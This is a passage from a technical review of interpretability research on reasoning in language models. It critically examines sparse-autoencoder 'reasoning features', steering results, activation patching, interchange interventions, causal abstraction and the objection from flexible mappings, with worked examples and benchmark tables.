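The best behavioural evidence for reasoning features is that all seven raised the AIME score and six raised the GPQA score. Feature 61104 did so with slightly shorter responses, so its gains can't be due to the model writing more.

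However, these gains are uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to four more correct answers, and the standard error of the unsteered score is about 9 percentage points. All seven features were compared with that same score, so if it was low by chance, every feature would seem to help. The gains on MATH-500 partly reflect selection, because the researchers also used that benchmark to choose which features to study further. Of the 46 features they screened, nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or slightly reduced it, and eight reduced it by up to 4 points.

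The paper's summary reports a 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 and responses that were 20.5% longer, but these figures come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the 2.2-point gain, with responses about 5% longer. Feature 16778 produced the 20.5% longer responses, with a gain of 0.8 points.

Ma and colleagues argue that even if the gains are real, a feature could still be a word detector. Amplifying a feature for "wait" makes the model more likely to write "wait", and the model then continues as it normally does after that word, perhaps by checking its work. The feature would have started the checking without representing anything about the error. Galichin and colleagues also report that their features exist in models with reasoning training but not in base models. This is consistent with the features representing reasoning or only detecting words, because reasoning training also teaches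 a model to use those words in a new way.

#### Words against symbols

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tried to exclude stylistic features from the comparison. They had GPT-4.1 write two solutions to each of 100 mathematics problems, one in words and one in symbols. They averaged each feature's activation over each solution and ranked the features by the absolute difference between the two averages. Features for commas and sentence breaks ranked low because they were about equally active on both solutions.

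The same subtraction would remove a feature that represented the reasoning itself. If both texts express the same argument, a feature for that argument should be about equally active on both. The remaining features distinguish verbal from symbolic writing, and the researchers labelled two of them "relationship statements involving variables" and "numeric expressions and mathematical components".

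Steering with these features raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Llama3-8B on all four test sets. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.67% to 85.67%, or nine more correct answers out of 300. The researchers searched for good features and steering strengths on the same 300 questions, so some improvement would be likely by chance.

They also developed a version that needs no SAE. For each problem, it takes the difference between the average activations on the two solutions, then finds the directions along which these differences are largest. On the same model, this version did better than SAE steering on two test sets, equally well on GSM8K and slightly worse on the fourth. The gains therefore don't depend on the SAE having isolated a meaningful feature. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, finds that simple baselines outperform SAEs.

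#### Moving features between runs

Chen, Plaat and van Stein took a more direct approach in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*. They gave a model the same GSM8K problem alone and after three examples with step-by-step solutions. They encoded the activation at the last token of each prompt as SAE features. They then copied some feature values from the run with examples into the run without them and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer rose.

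The rise was substantial in Pythia-2.8B. In one setting, copying just two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 3.2. If the logarithm is natural, that made the answer about 25 times as likely, though it may still have been unlikely. The same procedure had no reliable benefit in the much smaller Pythia-70M.

Chen and colleagues copied the features that differed most between the two runs and, as a control, features chosen at random. In Pythia-2.8B, the random features often worked better. The researchers infer that useful information is spread across many moderately active features. If so, ranking features by how much they differ between runs is a poor way to find the ones that matter.

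The result could also have less interesting explanations. The experiment used a separate SAE for each prompt format. If the two sets of feature values came from different SAEs, feature 500 in one would have no particular relationship to feature 500 in the other, and the ranking of features would be close to arbitrary. The activations also came from layer 2 of 32, before the model had written any reasoning, so the copied features could have carried information about the format of the examples, such as that a number should come next.

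### Trying to break the interpretation

Ma and colleagues treat each candidate as a hypothesis and look for counterexamples. They call a feature a *genuine reasoning feature* only if it meets three criteria:

- It is reliably active on reasoning text and much less active on other text.
- It does not become active on other text that merely contains words or phrases typical of reasoning.
- It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

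The contrastive ranking tests the first criterion. To test the second, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases on which each feature was most active, and inserted them into ordinary text. They did this in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start of a 64-token chunk, replacing random words, or adding a two-word phrase. They compared 500 altered chunks with 500 unaltered ones, calculated Cohen's d again, and classified each feature by its strongest response. They called features with a d of at least 0.8 "token-driven", those from 0.5 to 0.8 "partially token-driven", those from 0.2 to 0.5 "weakly token-driven", and the rest "context-dependent".

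In the 14 main combinations, 45% to 90% of candidates fell into one of the three token-driven groups. Three more models and two other ways of ranking features brought the total to 22 configurations, with a range of 43% to 96%. These shares include weak effects, which don't show that a feature only detects tokens. The table gives stricter figures for three of the configurations that used mathematics text.

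| Model and layer | Average d, reasoning against ordinary text | Average d after inserting tokens | Candidates with any effect | Candidates with a medium or large effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, layer 22 | 0.835 | 0.539 | 45% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 0.675 | 0.899 | 77% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, layer 27 | 0.888 | 1.471 | 89% | 75% |

In the two smaller models, inserting a few tokens increased activity more than real reasoning text did, which is strong evidence that many candidate features respond mainly to wording. The result for the 12-billion-parameter model is less decisive. Ma and colleagues point out that inserting tokens raised its features' average activation to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. But a few very active features dominate those averages. The medians were 26 for ordinary text, 69 after insertion and 144 for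 reasoning text, so for a typical feature the tokens accounted for less than half of the difference.

#### Counterexamples from a second model

Features that passed the token test could still respond to a style of writing. Ma and colleagues therefore gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's most activating tokens and texts and asked it to propose what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample. False positives were texts without reasoning that were meant to activate the feature, and they counted if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. False negatives were paraphrases of reasoning that were meant not to activate it, and they counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The process stopped after three successful counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds, and Gemini then gave a verdict on the feature.

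One feature in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct was active on a passage about Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away. The passage opened with a first-person statement of which numbers to examine and which operation to use. An impersonal paraphrase of the same subtraction did not activate the feature, but a description of someone stocking a break room did, because that text combined "I", "first" and adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". Gemini classified the feature as a detector of this pattern of words.

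The researchers tested up to 20 context-dependent features from each main configuration, 248 in total. Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. Another 126 tests in the eight additional configurations gave the same result.

The rankings are also evidence against a general reasoning feature. Such a feature should rank highly on both mathematics and general questions, but in the Gemma-3 models the two lists of 100 candidates shared only 11 to 32 features. However, the two kinds of text might require different types of reasoning.

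### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect these results. Training penalises an SAE for using many features at once. A word that recurs across reasoning texts needs only one feature, whereas the content of the reasoning varies and may need many. They prove a theorem that gives how much of each the SAE retains in a simplified case.

They write an activation as

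h = a·v + b·g

where v is the direction of the recurring cue and g is the varied content. The varied content is spread evenly over n other directions, all at right angles to v and to each other. Its component in each direction is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1/n, so its total energy, meaning the sum of the squared components, averages 1 for any n. The SAE already has one feature for each of the n + 1 directions. It chooses their strengths z to minimise

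‖h − Wz‖² + λ · Σ |zᵢ|

where the columns of W are the directions. Because these are at right angles, the SAE can solve for each one separately. The solution moves every component towards zero by λ/2, and sets components smaller than λ/2 to exactly zero. The theorem states that the average energy recovered from the varied content is at most

b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The cue and the varied content then have equal energy on average, and the cutoff λ/2 is 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 0.8², or 64%, of its energy. The result for the varied content depends on n. An exact formula in the proof gives the figures in the fourth column.

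| Directions n | Typical size of one component | Cutoff in standard deviations (u) | Varied content recovered | Theorem's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 32% | 103% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.0006% | 0.007% |

With 100 directions, a component must be more than two standard deviations from zero to survive, which happens about 5% of the time. With 400 directions, it must be more than four standard deviations from zero, and almost no components survive. The bound is loose, and with ten directions it imposes no constraint. Ma and colleagues also prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest features.

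The theorem assumes that reasoning content is spread thinly over many directions. If each piece of reasoning instead used just one of the 100 directions, with strength 1, the SAE would shrink that component to 0.8 and keep 64% of its energy, as it does for the cue. SAEs are designed for this second case, and the theorem doesn't establish which case is closer to real reasoning. A trained SAE can also learn new directions for common combinations, whereas the theorem's directions are fixed.

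In the mathematics, the cue can be any quantity that takes up a single direction and stays the same across examples, not just a word. A signal that the model has detected a mistake could fit that description, and the SAE would keep it too. Ma and colleagues reasonably describe their analysis as motivation for the experiments.

### How much the negative result rules out

The experiments show that contrastive selection often finds features of style, but they don't show that SAEs contain no features involved in reasoning. One reason is that the experiments measured activations while a model read text, and a model that reads "so we subtract 4 from 7" in someone else's solution may not be subtracting anything. The 64-token chunks add to this problem, because many would begin in the middle of a solution and omit the question. A model may also need to make inferences to predict the next word of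 an ordinary web page. Contrastive selection compares two kinds of text, and we can't assume that the model reasons while reading one and not the other.

The boundary between reasoning and other text is also debatable. One false positive described packing china by wrapping the plates separately, then cushioning the cups, then loading the box. Another explained what hikers must do to cross a mountain pass. Gemini classified both as non-reasoning, but they describe planning, and a feature that represented the division of a task into steps should respond to them. Some paraphrases also lose content. One, for a feature that had been active on a worked multiplication, mentions that patterns such as powers of ten make multiplication simpler but includes no calculation.

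Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, so all three steps depended on what it classed as reasoning. The activations were measured and did not depend on that classification. The verdicts would be more convincing if people had independently labelled the counterexamples as reasoning or not, without seeing the activations.

It is also unclear how demanding the test is. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes. Many features that researchers accept as representing a concept might fail the same test. Ma and colleagues could have checked this by running the procedure on features with an agreed meaning, such as a particular city or programming language. If most of those also failed, a score of 0 out of 248 would be weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

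Testing features one at a time can miss reasoning that is represented by several features together. Suppose a model represents "this approach has failed, so try another" with five features, each responding to a different wording. Each feature would fail the paraphrase test, but the group would pass. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be distributed over many features, and that a single feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. They limit their conclusion to individual features selected by contrastive methods.

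Their steering experiment warrants the most caution. They amplified the top three features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, using the same formula and strength (2) as Galichin and colleagues.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA is too large to call "minimal", as the paper's abstract does, although the discussion of the results also mentions degradations. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score about 25%, so a score of 13.6% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Such a strong intervention could have disrupted the model in many ways, so the experiment supports neither the claim that these features contribute to reasoning nor the claim that they have no effect. Testing weaker steering and random directions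 of the same size would help to separate these possibilities.

Even a feature that met all three criteria would only be a good detector of reasoning in text. None of the criteria requires the feature to affect the model's answer, so showing that the model uses it would require interventions.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

A feature can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. Before training, a transformer's weights are random numbers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found interpretable features. The metrics in the title measure how well a written description of a feature, usually from another language model, predicts when the feature is active.

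A random network still converts each token into its own vector, and later layers mix these vectors without entirely erasing the differences between them. An SAE can therefore use structure in the text to find a direction that corresponds to "wait", even though the network has learned nothing. A description such as "the word *wait*" would then predict well when that direction is active.

The finding means that a clear label and a high interpretability score are not evidence of learned computation, though it doesn't imply that features in trained models are meaningless. It also suggests an easy control for the contrastive method. Researchers could give a copy of the model random weights, train an SAE on it, and rank the SAE's features by Cohen's d on the same two collections of text. If the top features had values similar to the original ones, the original ranking would not be evidence that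 the model had learned anything about reasoning.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) proposes examining a feature's connections instead of the texts that activate it. Comparing the feature's input weights with the model's token vectors shows which tokens tend to activate it. Multiplying its output direction by the matrix that produces token scores shows which tokens it makes more likely. For a supposed reflection feature, the second calculation would quickly show whether its main direct effect is to promote words like "wait".

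They tested these predictions by switching features off. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they compared features linked to a coherent group of tokens with others of similar size at the same position. The linked feature had the larger effect on its top token's score in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and method.

Features without such links may still matter. In Gemma-2-9B, only about a quarter of features met the researchers' criteria for a link, although that share depends on their thresholds. A feature can also change which earlier tokens the next attention layer draws on, without favouring any particular word. Descriptions based on text would tend to miss this role, which could be important in reasoning, where a model has to retrieve the right quantity from earlier in the problem.

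### Features of longer passages

If SAEs favour words because they encode one token at a time, encoding longer passages might help. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) responds to the problem that Ma and colleagues identified. In its example, a feature for backtracking should respond when someone describes abandoning a blocked route and trying another, even if they never write "wait", but not to a request to wait by an entrance, which contains the word but involves no change of plan.

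*Chunk-level SAEs* average the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and encode the average. One version, Mean-Chunk, learns to reconstruct that average. Another, Cross-Chunk, learns to predict the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document, which the model processes separately. Neighbouring passages often share a subject but not exact wording, so Cross-Chunk training should favour features that capture the subject.

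The researchers trained both versions, along with token-level SAEs for comparison, on Qwen3.5-9B-Base using the same billion tokens. They sampled 1,000 features from each and counted how many represented a stable concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. The share was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for a standard token-level SAE. When they removed the cue words from passages with backtracking, Mean-Chunk detected 66% of them, while both token-level designs detected fewer than 5%.

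The low token-level scores, from a different model and test, support Ma and colleagues' conclusion. The 66% detection rate suggests that the SAE's design was at least partly responsible for the failure, and that the model's activations contain information about backtracking beyond the usual words. A detection rate has to be read together with the false alarm rate, since a feature that was always active would detect every passage.

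A successful chunk-level detector would be a better topic feature, but it would still only provide evidence about what a passage describes, because a base model processing text about a change of plan can represent the change without making one. Averaging also makes calculation harder to study. If the subtotal 12 is present in the activations at one token, averaging over 32 tokens reduces its contribution to about 3% of the total, and the SAE may discard it.

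*Step-level SAEs* may suit reasoning better than token-level ones. Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 design by Yang and colleagues that reconstructs one reasoning step at a time, given the text before it. The earlier text supplies the topic and much of the style, so the features should encode more of what the new step adds. They would still need the same tests as token-level features, including rewording, inserted cues and a comparison with a random network.

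## Testing whether the model uses an internal variable

Researchers test whether a model uses information contained in its activations by changing that information and checking whether the answer changes. If a model represents an intermediate quantity, such as the subtotal in the pens problem, and uses it to reach its output, that quantity is a *causal variable*.

### Why information can go unused

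Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give a simple example of unused information. They imagine a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", and add one neuron to one of its layers. The neuron has the value −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe could read the subject's gender from this neuron perfectly, but the neuron has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input.

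Real models don't contain such neatly useless neurons, but their activations keep a great deal of information about the prompt, whether or not later layers use it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, ignoring rounding. In the pens problem, a probe could still recover the numbers 3, 4 and 5 from such activations, and a probe flexible enough to multiply could also recover 12.

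*Parasite Features* treats a feature as having an input side, which determines its value, and an output side, which determines what it changes. A probe tests only the input side, and steering tests only the output side. To show that a model uses a subtotal, researchers need evidence about both sides of the same quantity.

### Ablation and activation patching

In an *ablation*, researchers replace a component's output with an uninformative value, usually zero or an average. An average is often safer because a component may never output zero in normal use, and later layers could fail only because they don't normally receive that value. If the answer stays the same, either the component wasn't necessary on that prompt or something else compensated for its loss. If the answer changes, the component mattered, but the ablation doesn't show what it contributed.

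Even a feature that represents only a prompt's topic can pass this test. In attribution graphs for addition problems, Lindsey and colleagues found many features that seemed to represent only that the prompt was about numbers, and others that made the model more likely to output a number. They consider such features essential to the model's function, but the features don't explain which number the model gives.

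*Activation patching* is more specific. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. They save an activation from the first run and insert it at the same layer and position in the second. If the second run's answer moves towards the first's, the activation carried information about the detail, and later layers responded to it.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used both techniques on problems about true and false statements. In one example, the clean prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C, which is true. The corrupted prompt makes B true as well, so C becomes false. The model has to answer at once, without a chain of thought. The researchers measure an intervention's effect as

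PD = P(correct answer) − P(opposite answer)

dPD = PD with the intervention − PD without it

When they patch a clean activation into the corrupted run, "correct" means correct for the clean prompt. Suppose that answer is "true", and on the corrupted prompt the model gives "true" a probability of 0.1 and "false" 0.9, so PD is −0.8. If a patch changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, PD rises to 0.4 and dPD is 1.2.

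### Where four open models process a logic problem

Chen and colleagues built 20,000 pairs of prompts covering 11 rules of propositional logic and wrote each pair in two orders, with the facts before or after the expression to evaluate. About half the problems needed two steps. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Researchers ablated one part of the prompt at a time, layer by layer. Removing the facts did the most damage in early layers, removing the expression in middle layers, and removing the query in late layers. This order was the same in all four models and held even when the facts came after the expression, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

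Patching showed that the relevant information gathers at a few tokens, such as the truth value at the end of a fact and the last token of the query. Restoring the facts' activations in late layers tended to have a larger effect on harder groups of problems, with an average correlation of 0.45 between difficulty and effect across the eight combinations of model and prompt order. The researchers suggest that a model keeps using the premises when it can't compress them into a single forward path.

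They then sorted *attention heads*, the units that make up an attention layer, into three groups by role. Some heads mark the boundaries between parts of the prompt, some carry information to the end of a part, and some look up the truth values. In the Qwen3 models, ablating 8 to 64 heads with one of these roles reduced accuracy far more than ablating random heads from outside the three groups. The lookup heads generally mattered most. The evidence that the roles are distinct comes only from Qwen3, because ablating eight heads of any role was enough to reduce Llama's accuracy to its minimum, and Mistral's accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers ablated random heads.

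The choice of problems further weakens the comparison between models. The researchers analysed only pairs where a model answered both prompts correctly. When the facts came first, these made up about 75% of pairs for the Qwen3 models, 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Random guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time, so the Llama and Mistral pairs could include many lucky guesses.

Even for Qwen3, the study gives stronger evidence about where the model needs each kind of information than about what it computes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the transformation the MLP layers perform, which could include the Boolean operations. Interventions also show less when there are only two possible answers, because almost any disturbance that overturns "true" will produce "false", whereas few disturbances would change an answer of 7 pens to exactly 11.

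### The interchange intervention

An *interchange intervention* uses a hypothesised algorithm to predict the answer that a swap should produce. For the pens problem, the algorithm might be "multiply the boxes by the pens in each, store the subtotal, then subtract the pens given away". The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a base problem and on a source problem.
2. Take the activations that supposedly encode the subtotal in the source run and put them in place of the corresponding ones in the base run.
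3. Make the same swap in the algorithm, so that it subtracts the base problem's last number from the source problem's subtotal.
4. Check whether the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

The procedure is a form of activation patching, and the inserted values are ones that the model produces on real inputs. This makes it less disruptive than forcing a feature to many times its normal strength. *Interchange accuracy*, or interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of tests in which the two answers agree:

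interchange accuracy = (number of swaps where the model's answer equals the algorithm's) / (number of swaps)

The table applies this to five swaps in an imaginary model.

| Base problem | Source problem | Source subtotal | Algorithm's answer after the swap | Model's answer after the swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 − 5 = 7 | 2 × 8 − 3 = 13 | 16 | 16 − 5 = 11 | 11 | Yes |
| 6 × 2 − 4 = 8 | 5 × 3 − 1 = 14 | 15 | 15 − 4 = 11 | 11 | Yes |
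| 2 × 7 − 6 = 8 | 3 × 3 − 2 = 7 | 9 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 8 | No |
| 5 × 4 − 9 = 11 | 6 × 3 − 5 = 13 | 18 | 18 − 9 = 9 | 13 | No |
| 4 × 3 − 2 = 10 | 2 × 6 − 5 = 7 | 12 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 10 | Yes |

The interchange accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. But the last row is not evidence for the algorithm, because both problems have the subtotal 12, so an intervention that did nothing would also match. Without that row, the accuracy is 2/4, or 50%.

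In the third row, the swap fails to change the base problem's answer, so the swapped activations may encode a subtotal that the model doesn't use there. In the fourth, the model gives the source problem's answer, which suggests that the swap moved a finished answer instead of a subtotal. Good test pairs therefore have a base answer, a source answer and a predicted answer that all differ.

#### When an algorithm describes a network

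The theory behind this test is *causal abstraction*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a physical system to implement an algorithm. Roughly, there must be a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

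τ(result of running the network under intervention i) = result of running the algorithm under intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, someone who changes the network and then translates the result gets the same outcome as someone who translates the change and then runs the algorithm.

Several units in the network can together encode a single variable in the algorithm. In one of their examples, the algorithm first checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal. The network has one unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another that computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Either unit alone can be zero when the inputs differ, but both are zero only when the inputs are equal, so the pair encodes the result of the check.

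In a language model, a variable may be spread over thousands of units. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for it by learning an *alignment map*, usually a rotation, that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. The method swaps a few of these coordinates between runs and converts the result back into an ordinary activation. Training adjusts the map so that the model's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible. Researchers then measure interchange accuracy on held-out pairs.

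### The Dallas case

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model completes the Dallas prompt using a two-step algorithm with the state as its intermediate variable. They replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

They also tested the two inputs to the second step separately. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that prepare the model to name a capital. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" did the reverse. Without the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and without the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. A single memorised link between the whole prompt and "Austin" would not produce these separate effects.

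The swap was not a pure interchange intervention. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which takes them outside their normal range. They also had to inject replacement features more strongly for places that aren't US states, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism. However, they labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they didn't choose the groups to make the swap succeed.

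Arora and colleagues found very similar two-step circuitry in another company's model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, according to *ADAG* (2026), a paper on describing attribution graphs automatically.

Lindsey and colleagues found a different kind of intermediate variable in poetry. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at the line break, the final word changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect, which is a useful control because a general push towards "green" should have worked there too. They found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined.

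These case studies don't show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku uses unwritten intermediate results, because they come from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying insight. Measuring interchange accuracy on a representative set of questions would show how often, for one algorithm at a time.

### A complete algorithm in a small transformer

Researchers can describe a mechanism more fully in a small model trained on one task. In 2024, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf, using a list of the tree's connections. They concluded that the model works backwards from the leaf, climbing one level of the tree per layer. It also works out other fragments of the path in parallel and stores them at particular token positions.

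They tested this account with probes for the intermediate results and with interventions on the activations that supposedly carried them. The account also implies that a model with a fixed number of layers can take only a limited number of steps before it has to answer. Researchers would like this much detail about large models, but a network trained on only one task has not learned competing shortcuts from general text, so its mechanism is weak evidence about how a large language model solves similar problems.

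### How MIB scores the methods

Until recently, researchers mostly tested their methods on models and tasks they chose themselves. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) provides shared models and tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes MIB's scoring and the results of an open competition based on it. MIB has two tracks, one for locating circuits and one for locating causal variables.

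A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to account for some behaviour. To test one, researchers keep the circuit intact and give everything outside it the values from a counterfactual prompt with a different answer. The score is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one. If m is 5 for the full model, −5 when every component has its counterfactual value, and 3 for the circuit, then f is 8/10, or 0.8.

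Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. Two measures summarise the results. CPR is the area under the curve of f against size, and is higher when circuits favour the right answer. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and is smaller when circuits behave like the full model. The distinction matters when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. On a task about which of two people in a sentence received something, the best entry for GPT-2 Small had a CPR of 2.43. Its circuits often favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did, presumably because they omitted components that work against it. CMD is the more relevant measure for explaining how a model reasons, including its mistakes.

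On addition and subtraction with Llama-3.1 8B, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, while the best existing method scored 0.00 after rounding. Researchers can therefore very accurately locate the parts of this model that do simple arithmetic. They could still be wrong about the algorithm, because they can find every necessary component without learning which ones hold a subtotal.

The causal-variable track measures interchange accuracy to test whether the model uses an internal variable. One such variable is the carry in two-digit addition. Adding 13 + 25 gives 38 with no carry, while 17 + 25 requires one. If the model stores the carry separately, moving it from the second problem to the first should change the first answer from 38 to 48.

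The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B. Each cell gives the average over layers, followed by the best layer in brackets. The last two columns are competition entries by one team, which added non-linear functions to DAS.

| Variable | Swap the whole activation | DAS | DAS with a simple non-linearity | DAS with a small extra network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 53% (62%) | 75% (83%) | 84% (89%) | 83% (89%) |
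| Country of a city | 47% (53%) | 58% (64%) | 70% (79%) | 70% (78%) |
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 46% (68%) | 77% (91%) | Not entered | 81% (94%) |
| Carry in addition | 35% (45%) | 54% (65%) | 53% (65%) | Not entered |

The non-linear versions did better on facts about cities but not on the carry. The carry was even harder to find in Gemma-2 2B, where DAS averaged only 31%. SAE features didn't help. On the carry in Llama, one method averaged 38% when it selected from SAE features and 47% when it selected from the activation's ordinary coordinates.

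A score may be low because the methods failed to find a carry variable that the model uses, or because the model doesn't use one. The second explanation is plausible because Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without carrying. If Llama does something similar, a method that found a perfect carry variable would be wrong about the model.

### The objection from flexible mappings

That possibility is the basis of the main objection to causal abstraction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, researchers can map *any* algorithm onto *any* network that solves the task. Besides solving the task, the network has to meet some fairly mild conditions:

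- There are only countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

The theorem holds because, if an activation identifies the whole problem, a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap and then select an activation that makes the network give that answer. In the pens problem, the map would do the arithmetic and the model would only output the result.

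The experiments suggest that such maps can also be found in practice. The researchers used the task about who received something. A typical sentence mentions Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave a mango to Juana. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names recur. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy was 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect results at every stage.

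The same caution applies here as with the interpretable features that SAEs find in untrained transformers. Arad and colleagues raise a similar concern about the non-linear entries in their competition and call for more controls before attributing the variables to the model.

#### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and in the Pythia experiments their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But this restriction assumes that models encode variables linearly, which is probably false for some of them. Sutter and colleagues also found that a linear map's interchange accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

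*Parasite Features* uses the gender neuron described above to show how a linear map can go wrong. Suppose the model also has a direction for grammatical number, and writes "are" when the value along it is positive and "is" when it is negative. The base sentence begins "The man next to the counter" and has gender −1. The source sentence begins "The woman next to the counter" and has gender +1. Both have number −0.5, so the model continues both with "is".

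Now suppose the learned map swaps a coordinate on the diagonal between gender and number. The sum of the two values is −1.5 in the base and 0.5 in the source, so the swap raises the sum by 2, adding 1 to each value. Number becomes +0.5, and the model writes "are". The experiment seems to confirm an algorithm in which women take plural verbs, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

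Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They report that maps only slightly more flexible than rotations found such features in real models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The same error could occur in the pens test. If the model holds an unused copy of the subtotal and has a direction that raises its answer, a learned map could link the two. Replacing 12 with 16 would then raise the answer from 7 to the predicted 11.

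What counts as a parasite is less clear in a real model than in the example, because the two directions have to be independent of each other in normal operation, and the researchers accept that this independence is difficult to define. A similar dispute arose earlier over interventions that use directions the model's output is normally insensitive to. Makelov and colleagues called the results illusions, while Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions isn't inherently a problem.

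#### Testing the map on new cases

Another reply is that the theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. The map had captured something about the particular names rather than the variable in the algorithm. MIB's private test set for this task also uses new names. For arithmetic, researchers could hold back particular numbers, wordings and step counts for testing.

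Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best studied alongside generalisation and prediction. They note that philosophers faced this problem long before language models existed. According to some early accounts of the mind, a physical system implements a computation if its states can be paired with the computation's states in the right order. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too permissive, because almost any system would meet it. Geiger and colleagues favour the view that a good mapping should support explanations that extend to new cases, and that a causal variable might help predict which of a model's answers are correct.

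Testing on new inputs can expose maps that memorise, but it doesn't rule out every spurious map. A direction that encodes gender will also encode it for new names, so a map that links it to verb number could generalise perfectly. It helps to run the same search on a network with random weights, and with a deliberately absurd algorithm like the one about women and plural verbs. If either scores as well as the proposed algorithm does on the trained model, that score is little evidence that the model uses the proposed algorithm.

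The objection is weakest when researchers don't train the map to produce the predicted answer. In the Dallas experiment, they trained the transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers, and didn't optimise the Texas and California features to make the model answer "Sacramento". If researchers found a subtotal in the same way, and moving it between problems made the model answer exactly 11, that would be better evidence that the model uses the subtotal than a higher interchange accuracy from a map trained on the answers.

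## Predicting a correct answer from hidden states

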